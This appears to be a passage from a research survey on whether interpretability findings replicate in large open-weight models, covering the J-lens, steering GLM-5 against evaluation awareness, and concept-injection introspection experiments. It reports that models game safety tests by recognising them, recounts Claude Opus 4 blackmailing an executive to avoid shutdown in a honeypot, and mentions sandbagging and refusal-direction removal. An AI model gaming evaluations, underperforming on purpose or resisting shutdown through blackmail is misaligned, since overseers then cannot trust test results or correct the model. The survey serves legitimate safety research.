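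A success is also expected in most cases, which limits what anyone can learn from it. Suppose a probe would succeed 95% of the time if the two models shared a mechanism and 85% of the time if they did not. A success then raises the odds of a shared mechanism by a factor of only 95/85, or about 1.12. A failure is more informative because it cuts those odds to a third (5/15).

### The Jacobian lens

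Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It adds one step to the logit lens, multiplying the activation h by a matrix J before applying the output layer U:

logit lens: scores = U(h)

J-lens: scores = U(Jh)

J describes the average effect of a small change in h on the activation near the end of the model. Researchers estimate it from gradients over a sample of text. The aim is to find the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, even if its layer stores information in a different format from the last layer.

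Fireworks AI applied this lens to Kimi K3, a very large open model, and to the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The company reports that the lens picked up words associated with the final output before the model had written them. This is evidence that the model contains information about its output in advance, but it doesn't show that the model uses these intermediate words to reach its answer.

The Hugging Face page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* offers downloadable lenses for a model with about 280 billion parameters. The developers of the lenses estimated J from 25 texts of at most 128 tokens each. One of the two versions uses ordinary gradients. The other keeps the router's choices fixed, along with the coefficients that mix V4's parallel residual streams, so it leaves out any effect of rerouting. A similar collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers several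 other open models and mentions one with 122 billion parameters.

These files make it possible to test Anthropic's conclusions on a large open model, but they are not such a test themselves.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a very small model. It compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 new prompts, counting how often each recovered the word the model would predict next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. A bug is unlikely to be the cause, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was set to leave activations unchanged, and its gradients were correct to within one part in a million.

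The choice of measure may explain part of the result. The logit lens is best at predicting the immediate next word, whereas the words that Fireworks AI describes belong to the output as a whole. It is also possible that the J-lens works only in larger models, in which case a finding from a large model would not carry over to a small one. Researchers usually worry that findings from small models will not carry over to large ones.

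### Other findings from smaller models

Induction heads are among the best-known findings in small transformers. When a text contains "Bob Smith" and later "Bob", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Bob" and makes "Smith" more likely. Prakash and colleagues stress that a lookback differs because the model copies the reference information both to where the content is stored and to where it is used. Their results for the 405B model therefore do not replicate the induction-head finding.

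The first part of such a test would take little compute. A researcher could run one random sequence of tokens twice in a row and record which of the 405B model's 16,128 heads attend, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current token's first appearance. The researcher could then switch off those heads and, for comparison, an equal number of random heads, and measure the effect.

A linear truth direction is a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The speed tests of vLLM-Lens included lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, but running times don't show how accurate the probes are. A full test would also add the direction to the activations and check whether the model then treats false statements as true.

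Researchers found that in smaller chat models, the refusal direction alone largely controls whether the model declines a request. CAISI's warning about abliteration implies that something similar works in far larger models, but the warning doesn't measure the effect.

The table combines these findings with some from earlier sections. "Not searched" means the table doesn't cover tests above 100 billion parameters, though such tests may well exist.

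| Finding | First found in | Largest model tested | Strength of replication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking by lookbacks | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Effect, and part of the algorithm | Success with whole activations; specific directions and heads untested |
| Entity binding by ordering IDs | Smaller language models | Llama 3.1 405B | Effect | Success with whole activations; specific directions untested |
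| Super experts | Smaller MoE models | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Effect | Success: removing ten experts ruins the model |
| Steering with SAE features from the first token of the answer | Smaller dense models | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Effect, in altered form | Failure, but steering works after the opening phrase |
| Jacobian lens | Anthropic's work | Kimi K3 (2.8T) | Information at most | The lens gives readable words; their causal role is untested |
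| Detecting injected concepts | Claude models | Llama 3.1 405B | None | Failure: 0 of 400 trials |
| Induction heads | Small transformers | Not searched | – | – |
| Linear truth directions | Smaller language models | Not searched | – | – |
| Single refusal direction | Smaller chat models | Not searched | – | – |

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports the result on injected concepts, which a later section covers. Evaluation awareness and latent language also have their own sections.

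No finding in the table fully reaches the highest strength. The successful results also come from three different models, so together they don't describe any one model in detail.

### Why successes may be over-reported

A failed replication is harder to publish than a successful one, because it may mean either that the finding doesn't hold in the larger model or that the researcher made a mistake. Mistakes are easy to make when a model is split across many GPUs, and ruling them out takes time. Both of the outright failures above, on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.1 405B, appeared as posts on the discussion forum LessWrong.

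Even a moderate bias toward publishing successes can distort the apparent success rate. Suppose 20 teams test small-model findings on large models, and half of the tests succeed. If the teams publish nine of the ten successes but only three of the ten failures, readers will see a success rate of 75% instead of 50%.

Prakash and colleagues reasonably chose models that could do the task, since a model that guesses has no mechanism to find. They therefore tested whether capable models share a mechanism, not whether every model above a certain size has it.

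A large model also has more layers to test. Suppose a probe finds no real information at any layer, so its expected accuracy on 100 yes-or-no questions is 50%. If the layers were independent, a researcher who tested all 126 layers of the 405B model and reported the best would get about 63% by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real increase would be smaller, but the best of 126 layers will still look better than the best of 32.

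Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layers in advance. For the pointer at the final colon, the 70B results predict an effect between layers 54 and 82 of the 405B model. If the effect appeared only at layers 20 to 30, the finding would have failed to replicate at the same relative depth, even if the patched model answered "beer" every time.

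## Steering GLM-5 when it recognises a test

Anthropic had used steering to find out whether its Claude models behave well in safety tests only because they recognise the tests. Outsiders can't repeat this on Claude because its weights are closed. In 2026, Joseph Bloom's Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated it on GLM-5, Z.ai's 744-billion-parameter open-weight model. This differs from most replications, which carry a finding from a small open model to a large one.

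### Recognising a test and gaming it

UK AISI uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour as a result. Recognition and the resulting change in behaviour need different evidence, so the two have separate terms here. "Evaluation awareness" means only that a model recognises an evaluation, and "evaluation gaming" means that this recognition changes its behaviour.

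Gaming makes a good test result hard to interpret. Suppose a model declines to blackmail anyone in all 100 runs of a test. It may never blackmail anyone, or it may do so only when it thinks the situation is real. Another thousand runs of the same test would not show which is true. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) reports in its background section that the model gave no misaligned answers in safety tests before its release, but its reasoning mentioned an evaluation more than 80% of the time.

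Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises a test. A model may recognise a test without saying so, or raise the possibility and then reject it. When Anthropic chose case studies from a set of simulated deployments, it picked transcripts in which the model never says it is in an evaluation, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

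### GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 in the blackmail scenario

AISI's team reported its first result in *We found an open weight model that games alignment honeypots* (2026). GLM-5 showed signs of gaming honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. The team also tested Kimi K2.5, which is larger than GLM-5.

One of the honeypots is the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests. The model handles email for a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. In a run quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled "the 5pm wipe". Transformer also reports the main objection to such tests, that the researchers set out to produce blackmail and kept trying until they got it. The blackmail rate is therefore a poor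 measure of how often a model would do this in real use, but it can still be useful for comparing the same model with and without steering.

In AISI's study, Kimi K2.5 mentioned an evaluation in roughly a quarter of its runs. It blackmailed about as often in those runs as in the others, so there was no visible sign that it used its awareness to game the test.

Comparing runs in this way can mislead, because the runs that contain the remark may differ in other ways from the runs that don't. Suppose a model mentions the test in 40 of 100 runs and blackmails in 2 of those 40, but blackmails in 30 of the other 60. The rates are 5% and 50%. Gaming could explain the gap, but so could longer reasoning in some runs, if it makes the model more likely both to notice the test and to see that blackmail is wrong. The comparison can also miss gaming. If Kimi K2.5 recognised the test in every run but said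 so in only a quarter of them, the two groups of runs would show similar behaviour even if it were gaming the test.

How often a model remarks that it is being tested also depends heavily on the prompt. In a different scenario about a funding email, Kimi K2.5 mentioned an evaluation in only about 7% of runs. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed several open-weight models on Anthropic's scenarios and found that most of them almost never mentioned being tested. The plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the setting, and even capable models stopped making such remarks when instructions to reflect on their own situation were deleted.

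Steering could avoid these problems. The researcher sets the level of awareness directly, so it does not depend on whatever else varied between runs.

### From two sentences to a steering vector

AISI's second post, *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, followed the method in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The steering vector is the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting texts, such as a description of a real deployment and a description of a safety evaluation.

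Adding this vector during the blackmail scenario should push the model towards treating the scenario as real, and subtracting the vector should push the model towards treating the scenario as a test. If adding the vector makes the model blackmail more often, the researcher concludes that its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

It matters which token's activations the researcher subtracts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used 204 prompts in which the model picks an answer. A fixed position often landed on padding or the end-of-sequence marker, so the paper used the closing bracket of the chosen answer, where the model has just read its choice. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write.

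AISI added its vectors at all layers, as Anthropic had. Even small additions can then build up, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If each of GLM-5's 80 layers received a vector 1% as long as the stream, and the vectors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 80% of the stream's length. Real vectors differ between layers, so the total is smaller, but it is still larger than the strength at a single layer suggests. To check that GLM-5 still worked under steering, the team ran MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and BFCL, a test of how well a model calls software tools.

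### The book on the shelf

The team also built control vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to tests or safety, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" in place of "bottom". A vector from this pair should have no effect on blackmail.

Steering GLM-5 with a control vector affected whether it resorted to blackmail, according to Smith in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none and to frequent remarks that the scenario was an evaluation. The effect on blackmail was comparable to that of a vector named after Hua and colleagues, which was derived by contrasting evaluation with deployment. The summary doesn't give the rates or the number of runs, so "comparable" could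 mean a gap of two percentage points or fifteen. With 100 runs per condition and rates near 50%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of 7 points, and reliably detecting a true gap of 10 points takes about 400 runs per condition.

GLM-5's behaviour also did not always change steadily as steering strength increased. Some vectors made GLM-5 mention the test less often and misbehave less in the runs where it didn't mention the test, the opposite of what we would expect if it were gaming the test.

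If the finding holds, a rise in blackmail after steering towards deployment isn't enough to show that the model was gaming the test. That conclusion depends on the vector having changed blackmail by changing what the model took the situation to be, but a steering vector of the same size about shelves can also change blackmail. Suppose the blackmail rate is 20% without steering, 50% with the deployment vector and 48% with the shelf vector. The deployment vector raises blackmail by 30 percentage points, but only 2 of those points can be attributed to its meaning.

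The shelf result has at least two possible explanations. One is that any strong push disturbs a finely balanced decision, and "bottom shelf" happens to tip it towards blackmail. In that case the steering experiment is not evidence for or against gaming. The other is that the shelf vector may overlap by accident with the model's representation of a test. The vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned an evaluation, and the model blackmailed less when it mentioned one more, as expected if it were gaming. Stilted example sentences about books do resemble test material more than ordinary email does, though it is hard to see why the top shelf should resemble it more than the bottom. If this second explanation is right, GLM-5 may well be gaming, and the shelf vector is a flawed control.

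A researcher could check this with one more experiment. If u is the evaluation direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the control vector, then

c′ = c − (c · u)u

is the control with the overlap taken out. If c′ no longer affects blackmail, the overlap explains the result. If c′ works as well as c, something else does. The check is only as good as u, which may miss part of how GLM-5 represents a test.

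The shelf vector also seems to come from a single pair of sentences. Averaging over 270 pairs, the number used for the automated-grading vector, would reduce accidental differences about 16-fold (the square root of 270). If the researcher scales every vector to the same length, enlarging the small difference between two nearly identical sentences also enlarges its accidental part.

According to Smith, the AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming, but wants more work done before anyone relies on them.

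### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic did use controls. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which steered with SAE features related to evaluations and with contrasts such as one between a fictional and a real scenario. The model then mentioned being tested less often. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that steering with one vector, taken from a contrast between testing and conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced spoken awareness of being tested. Its other awareness vectors and random directions had much smaller effects on both.

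Random directions are an easier control to beat than the shelf vector. In a residual stream as wide as Kimi K2's, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.012 with any given direction, so nearly all of the push is along directions that matter little to the decision. The difference between two real sentences lies along directions that the model uses for ordinary text, which are far more likely to affect what it does next. Opus 4.6 might therefore pass Anthropic's control and fail AISI's, but only Anthropic can test this.

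Only one of several awareness vectors had a sizeable effect. This also fits poorly with the idea that the model games its tests, because any vector that reduces awareness should then increase misbehaviour. Perhaps the others did not reduce awareness enough. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, which describes activations in words, to estimate unspoken awareness in the blackmail scenario. The estimate was very high without steering and still fairly high with it. But an oracle might infer "this is a test" from "fictional company" and "chance to blackmail" even if Claude had not, so it is uncertain how much awareness remained.

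Random directions can also affect a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tested how the language model OLMo continues stories, a random direction lowered the share of outcomes labelled "social" by 7.8 percentage points at the highest strength. The results for the intended and random directions differed by 34 points when steering one way and 25 points when steering the other. These differences are convincing, although a single random direction can't show how large an effect others would have had. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions of the same length as the steering vector. The steering vector's average effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 standard deviations, depending on which random direction's effect was subtracted. It fell to zero when the study reversed how the answers were coded, so even a vector with a much larger effect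 than random directions may not control the concept it is named after.

### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

With Claude and GLM-5, nobody knows how the model would behave if it believed the scenario, so there is nothing to check the steered behaviour against. Hua and colleagues solved this by training a model with a habit they had chosen themselves. They used a Llama Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters and trained it in two steps:

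1. They continued its pretraining on documents about the model itself. These said that it writes Python type hints (notes in code on what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means a test.
2. They then had the model write code in evaluation settings and trained it further on the examples that did contain type hints.

The trained model wrote type hints more often when a cue suggested it was in a test. Steering towards deployment reduced them even when the cue was present, so the method recovered what the researchers knew to be the model's deployment behaviour. They computed the vector from the original model, before this training, so it can't have worked simply by picking up the new link between tests and type hints. An auditor could likewise compute a vector from an early checkpoint of a real model.

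Hua and colleagues show that steering can work, but not that it worked on GLM-5. Type hints are also a convenient marker because nothing else depends on them. A decision to blackmail, however, involves the model's view of the executive, its own instructions and the likely consequences, and a steering vector might shift any of these.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a later study with a similar design, found a weaker effect. It also trained a model to show a marker in tests. It tried vectors at eleven groups of layers and three strengths, and kept the setting that changed the marker most without lowering accuracy by more than 5 points on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions.

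| Steering | Measured on | Marker without steering | Marker with steering | StrategyQA accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards deployment | 200 test questions | 98.2% | 76.0% | 74.8%, 73.5% |
| Towards evaluation | 195 ordinary user prompts | 4.4% | 23.6% | 74.8%, 72.0% |

The vector worked in both directions, and a drop of 22 points on 200 questions is far larger than chance would produce, even for the best of 33 settings. But the drop closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two rates without steering. If steering had the same partial effect on a real model, a reassuring result would be unreliable. A model that blackmails in 40% of real cases and never in recognised tests might blackmail in only 10% of steered runs, if behaviour changed in proportion to awareness.

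### What would settle the question for GLM-5

A single unrelated vector is too few for a fair comparison, because the effects of unrelated vectors may vary widely. The researcher should compare the intended vector with a set of unrelated ones, all built from the same number of pairs and scaled to the same length. With 19 unrelated vectors, an intended vector that was no better than the rest would still have the largest effect 5% of the time. The researcher should also fix the strength and layers before looking at blackmail rates, because a wide search over settings makes any vector more likely to show a large effect by luck.

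Even a vector that beats all the others may affect blackmail directly, rather than by changing whether the model thinks it is being tested. To check, the researcher could apply the vector in a second scenario that is realistic enough for the model to behave as if deployed even without steering. Suppose steering raises blackmail from 5% to 45% in the obvious test, and the unsteered rate in the realistic scenario is 45%. If steering leaves that second rate near 45%, the vector seems to work by removing recognition, since it has no effect when the model doesn't suspect a test. If the rate rises to 85%, the vector promotes blackmail directly. AISI already has a tool, built on the open-source audit tool Petri, that simulates realistic deployments and could supply the second scenario. The weak point of this check is showing that the model believes the scenario is real.

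Tests that a model would game by scoring low would also help. A model that hides its abilities in a dangerous-skills test should score higher when steered towards deployment, while general disruption would lower its score. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* studied this kind of deliberate underperformance in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's direction distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of about 0.81, but it did not detect the underperformance.

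The team has also tried vectors that change what the model believes a test is for, such as measuring safety or capability, without changing its belief that it is being tested. Smith reports that early results were at least as strong as those from suppressing awareness. Similarly, in the automated-grading study, steering a model towards expecting an automatic grader made its behaviour worse than steering it towards expecting a human evaluator. If beliefs about the grader matter this much, "test or real" may be too coarse a contrast. However, these vectors need the same controls.

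### Size, training or distillation

AISI could run this experiment only on a model that games its tests, or at least appears to. A model that hardly ever mentions or reacts to a test leaves almost nothing to suppress. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this floor effect in four Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, where a judge's scores were already close to zero before any steering. This is a good practical reason to work on GLM-5, and vLLM-Lens, AISI's steering plug-in, makes it feasible. It is unclear whether GLM-5 differs from these models because of its size.

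*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, provides the best evidence that evaluation awareness increases with model size. It probed 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that evaluation awareness followed a power law in model size. But a probe measures only whether a model's activations distinguish tests from deployment, so the result doesn't show that larger models game tests more. It is also unclear where GLM-5 belongs on the curve, because it has ten times as many total parameters as the largest model in the study, but its 40 billion active parameters fall within the range studied. In smaller reasoning models, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness changed compliance with harmful requests,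 but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

Among very large models, size doesn't predict the ranking. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research scored Kimi K2.6 at 60%, GLM 5.1 at 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 17% on a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. V4 Pro scored lowest despite having more total and active parameters than GLM-5 or Kimi K2, the predecessors of the other two. Neo Research attributed its low score to weaker reasoning. These figures deserve little weight on their own because they are second-hand and the article doesn't distinguish recognising the test from adjusting to it.

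The evidence for training is more direct. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during post-training, while its size stayed the same. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, because it trains a model on huge numbers of artificial tasks and rewards it for whatever the grader accepts. *GLM-5* describes new methods for this kind of training on long agent tasks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found a possible effect of this training in Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. In 2,544 runs on biology tasks, the model kept referring to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its reasoning guessing what the test's author wanted.

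Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, could also explain some of the remarks. If a developer trained a new model on text from a Claude model that often comments on tests, the new model could learn to make similar comments without recognising tests. It would then mention evaluations without changing its behaviour, much as Kimi K2.5 does. No public information settles whether GLM-5's training data included such text.

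Olmo 3 can help separate the effects of size and training, because its developers released checkpoints from four stages of training at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measured all eight, but every baseline was near zero, so the results can't show much. Repeating the comparison on a model that does game its tests would require its base weights and intermediate checkpoints. If training were the cause, researchers could produce the behaviour in a smaller model, as Hua and colleagues did, and do most of the work there for far less money. They would still need GLM-5 as evidence that the behaviour arises without deliberate training.

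## Whether large open models detect concepts injected into them

AISI's attempt to use steering to stop GLM-5 from recognising a test could fail if the model notices the steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when they are steered. In his method, called concept injection, a researcher steers a model with the vector for a concept and asks whether it notices an injected thought. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models, including two with more than 200 billion parameters.

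### One trial and four rates

To make a vector for "bread", the researcher records the activation at the last token before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average activation for many other words. The model then reads a prompt explaining that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. The researcher asks whether it detects a thought and what the thought is about. In injection trials, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answers; control trials omit this step.

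In one of Lindsey's examples, the vector was the model's activations on text in capital letters minus its activations on ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. Without the vector, it reported no injected thought. The model claimed to notice something before it had written anything about loudness, so it can't have worked out that a thought was injected by reading its own answer.

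Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, distinguish four rates:

- The **detection rate** is the share of injection trials in which the model says it detects a thought.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of control trials in which it says the same.
- The **introspection rate** is the share of injection trials in which it both claims detection and names the right concept.
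- The **forced identification rate** is the share in which it names the right concept after the researcher has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for it.

Suppose a model claims detection in 40 of 100 injection trials, names the right concept in 5 of those 40, and never claims detection in 100 control trials. Its detection rate is 40%, its false-positive rate is 0%, and its introspection rate is 5%. Such a model can detect an injection but usually can't identify the injected concept.

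At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 had an introspection rate of about 20% over 50 words. It had no false positives in 100 control trials, so the true false-positive rate is probably below 3%. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then only 9 of 100 trials succeeded.

### Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B

The largest replication used Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The team injected 821 concepts at layers 20 to 90, with strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen and 7 to 10 for Llama. Detection claims appeared in none of either model's control trials. They appeared in about 30–60% of Qwen's injection trials at the higher strengths, and in at least 25% of Llama's at its best layer.

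This result differs from that of an earlier attempt with Llama 3.1 405B, which found no successes in 400 trials. Steering strength may explain the difference, since the larger study also found much lower detection rates for Llama at strengths of 3 to 6. The earlier result does not show that the model lacks the effect, because a researcher can easily miss it.

Both models were much worse at naming the concept. At layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 to 6, more than 85% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Qwen may simply tend to produce this word, because without any injection it answers "Name a word" with "apple" 97% of the time. That explanation doesn't work for Llama, which almost never answers "apple" to the same request, yet "apple" was still its most common wrong guess, at 21%. Similarly, when a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals wrongly claimed to detect a concept in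 control trials, its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant".

Two further experiments on Qwen distinguished detecting an injection from naming the concept. In the first, the team injected the vector only while the model read the prompt, not while it answered. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The second measured when guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. The model therefore probably gets some answers right because the vector keeps pushing it towards the word as it writes, rather than because it had identified the concept when it claimed detection.

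The team also injected the vector into Qwen and Llama while asking them whether a different, fictional AI had received an injection. At many layers, the models answered yes about as often as when asked about themselves, although they had no evidence about the other AI. At early layers, they answered yes less often about the other AI, which a previous version of the paper took as a sign that the models had direct access to their own states. The latest version withdraws much of that claim because equally long prompts about the model itself also lowered the rate, so prompt length could explain the gap.

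### A circuit for saying "no"

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found a detection rate of about 39%. They then examined the later feed-forward layers with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct a layer's output from its input.

They propose that detection works in two stages:

1. The injected vector activates "evidence carriers", a very large number of features in the layers just after the injection. Each responds weakly to changes in its own preferred direction.
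2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in layers 45 to 61, which otherwise make the model answer "no". When the gates are quiet enough, the model can answer "yes".

Resetting the gates to their values without injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into control runs made the model report detection in up to 25.1% of them. Naming the concept depended much less on the gates, since resetting them reduced forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports the split between detection and naming seen in Qwen3-235B.

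Post-training seems to create most of this ability. Gemma's base model claimed detection in about 40% of trials, whether or not anything had been injected. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of training. It first distinguished trials with an injection from those without one after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The pattern is similar in Claude, whose base models also had many false positives and no net success.

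Training can also hide a model's ability to detect injected concepts. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A trained vector that was always present raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false positives. A low score under the standard prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect injections.

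### Detecting an injection after it has stopped

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed. They removed the vector before asking the model about the injection, so the model could detect it only through what remained in its attention cache.

Injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% with the plain question, but from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a text explaining how a model might access its earlier states. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal in the late layers that mostly disappeared in the last two or three layers. The largest replication also found that injection raised "yes" relative to "no" inside Qwen3-235B even when the model's final answer was "no".

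Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine, shown in a new random order each time. The model had to answer with a number, so a general tendency to write "bread" or "yes" couldn't produce a correct answer. With the explanatory text, the model's predictions carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, where perfect identification would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Results varied greatly by concept. The predictions favoured "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was the right answer, but also 43% of the time overall, and they almost never favoured "cats" or "bread". These figures come from a logit-lens reading at layer 62 of 64, so they show that information about the concept survives to that layer, but not that the model can report it.

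### The "yes" bias

A simpler explanation is that injection makes "yes" more likely for any question that the model normally answers "no". Macar and colleagues report that Godet found this in Mistral-22B, where injection shifted answers toward "yes" similarly for the introspection question and for questions such as whether 1 + 1 equals 3.

Lindsey had injected the same vectors during unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss a shift. If d is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and those are the only two answers, then

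P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose injection raises d, the log-odds of "yes", by 6 for every question. If d starts at −12 for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" rises from 0.0006% to 0.25%, a change nobody would notice. If d starts at −5 for the question about injected thoughts, the same shift raises the probability from 0.7% to 73%.

A post on LessWrong therefore compared the shifts in d directly in 14 open models, including Qwen3-235B. On average, injection shifted d only 0.013 more on the introspection question than on the factual questions, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But the difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion. Injection generally seemed to pull d towards zero, making both "no" and "yes" answers less confident. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general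 push towards "yes" fully explained the effect in its small open models, but cautions that this may not hold for larger ones.

The largest replication asked 20 unrelated questions, with 750 injected trials for each question and model. Most "yes" rates stayed below 3%. One exception was the question of whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, where the rate rose to 22.7%. This control has the same weakness as Lindsey's, but the team also measured the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" inside the models. Injection left this ratio at or below its normal level in most layers for the unrelated questions, but raised it at least a million-fold for the introspection question, even in trials where the model answered "no". This is good evidence that injection does not push the models equally towards "yes" on every question.

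Injections had more effect on questions framed like the experiment. When the prompt said that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind in half of the trials, Qwen always denied that he had done so if nothing was injected into Qwen itself, but said yes in up to 12–16% of trials with an injection. This is well below the 30–60% detection rate for real injections, but some of those detections are probably due to the same bias toward saying yes.

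Macar and colleagues found that in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model claimed to detect an injected concept whether the injected vector was the difference between the two concept vectors or its exact opposite. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, since one of the two should push towards "no". A disturbance that weakens any confident answer could produce both results, and the gate circuit looks somewhat consistent with this, since many of its features are active around negative answers in general. Measuring the gates while injecting concepts during questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" would help test this explanation.

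The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are harder to explain as a loss of confidence. If injection only pulls d towards zero, the probability of "yes" can't rise above 50%, and average accuracy across injection and control trials can't exceed 75%, even with a perfect score on the controls. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with the explanatory text. A stronger push towards "yes" specific to this kind of question could still produce that score, so tests without a yes-or-no answer are better. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), models had to say which of ten tokens had received the injection. All three models beat the 10% expected from guessing, whether the labels were in order or shuffled.

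### Unusual text or an injected vector

Even a model without a "yes" bias may detect only that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

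Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so the model might have access to its state but be wrong about the cause. This is a fair point, but the evidence then supports only the claim that models can detect a disturbance, sometimes with partial information about its content. It doesn't show that a model has a separate process for monitoring its own activations, which is what Singh and colleagues mean by introspection in the strong sense.

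### Whether the effect grows with size

| Model | Study | Injected layers | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | one, about two-thirds deep | 2 | introspection rate about 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 37 of 62 | 4 | detection rate about 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 21–42 of 64 | 20 | average accuracy 50.1% with plain prompt, 69.6% with explanation |
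| Llama 3.3 70B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 26–53 of 80 | 2.5 | 75.2% with plain prompt, 37.9% with explanation |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 26–53 of 80 | 10 | 55% with plain prompt, 88.6% with explanation |
| Qwen3-235B | largest replication | one at a time, 20–90 of 94 | 3.5–6 | detection rate about 30–60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | largest replication | one at a time, 20–90 of 126 | 7–10 | detection rate at least 25% at best layer |

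The table shows no clear trend. The explanatory text helped both Qwen2.5 models but made Llama 3.3 70B claim detection in 97% of control trials. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection with their prompts, although it has the highest accuracy in the table. Macar and colleagues found a higher detection rate in Qwen3-235B than in Gemma 3 27B under the same prompts, but the two models also differ in architecture and training. Among the Claude models, the two most capable did best, but the others' ranking didn't closely follow capability.

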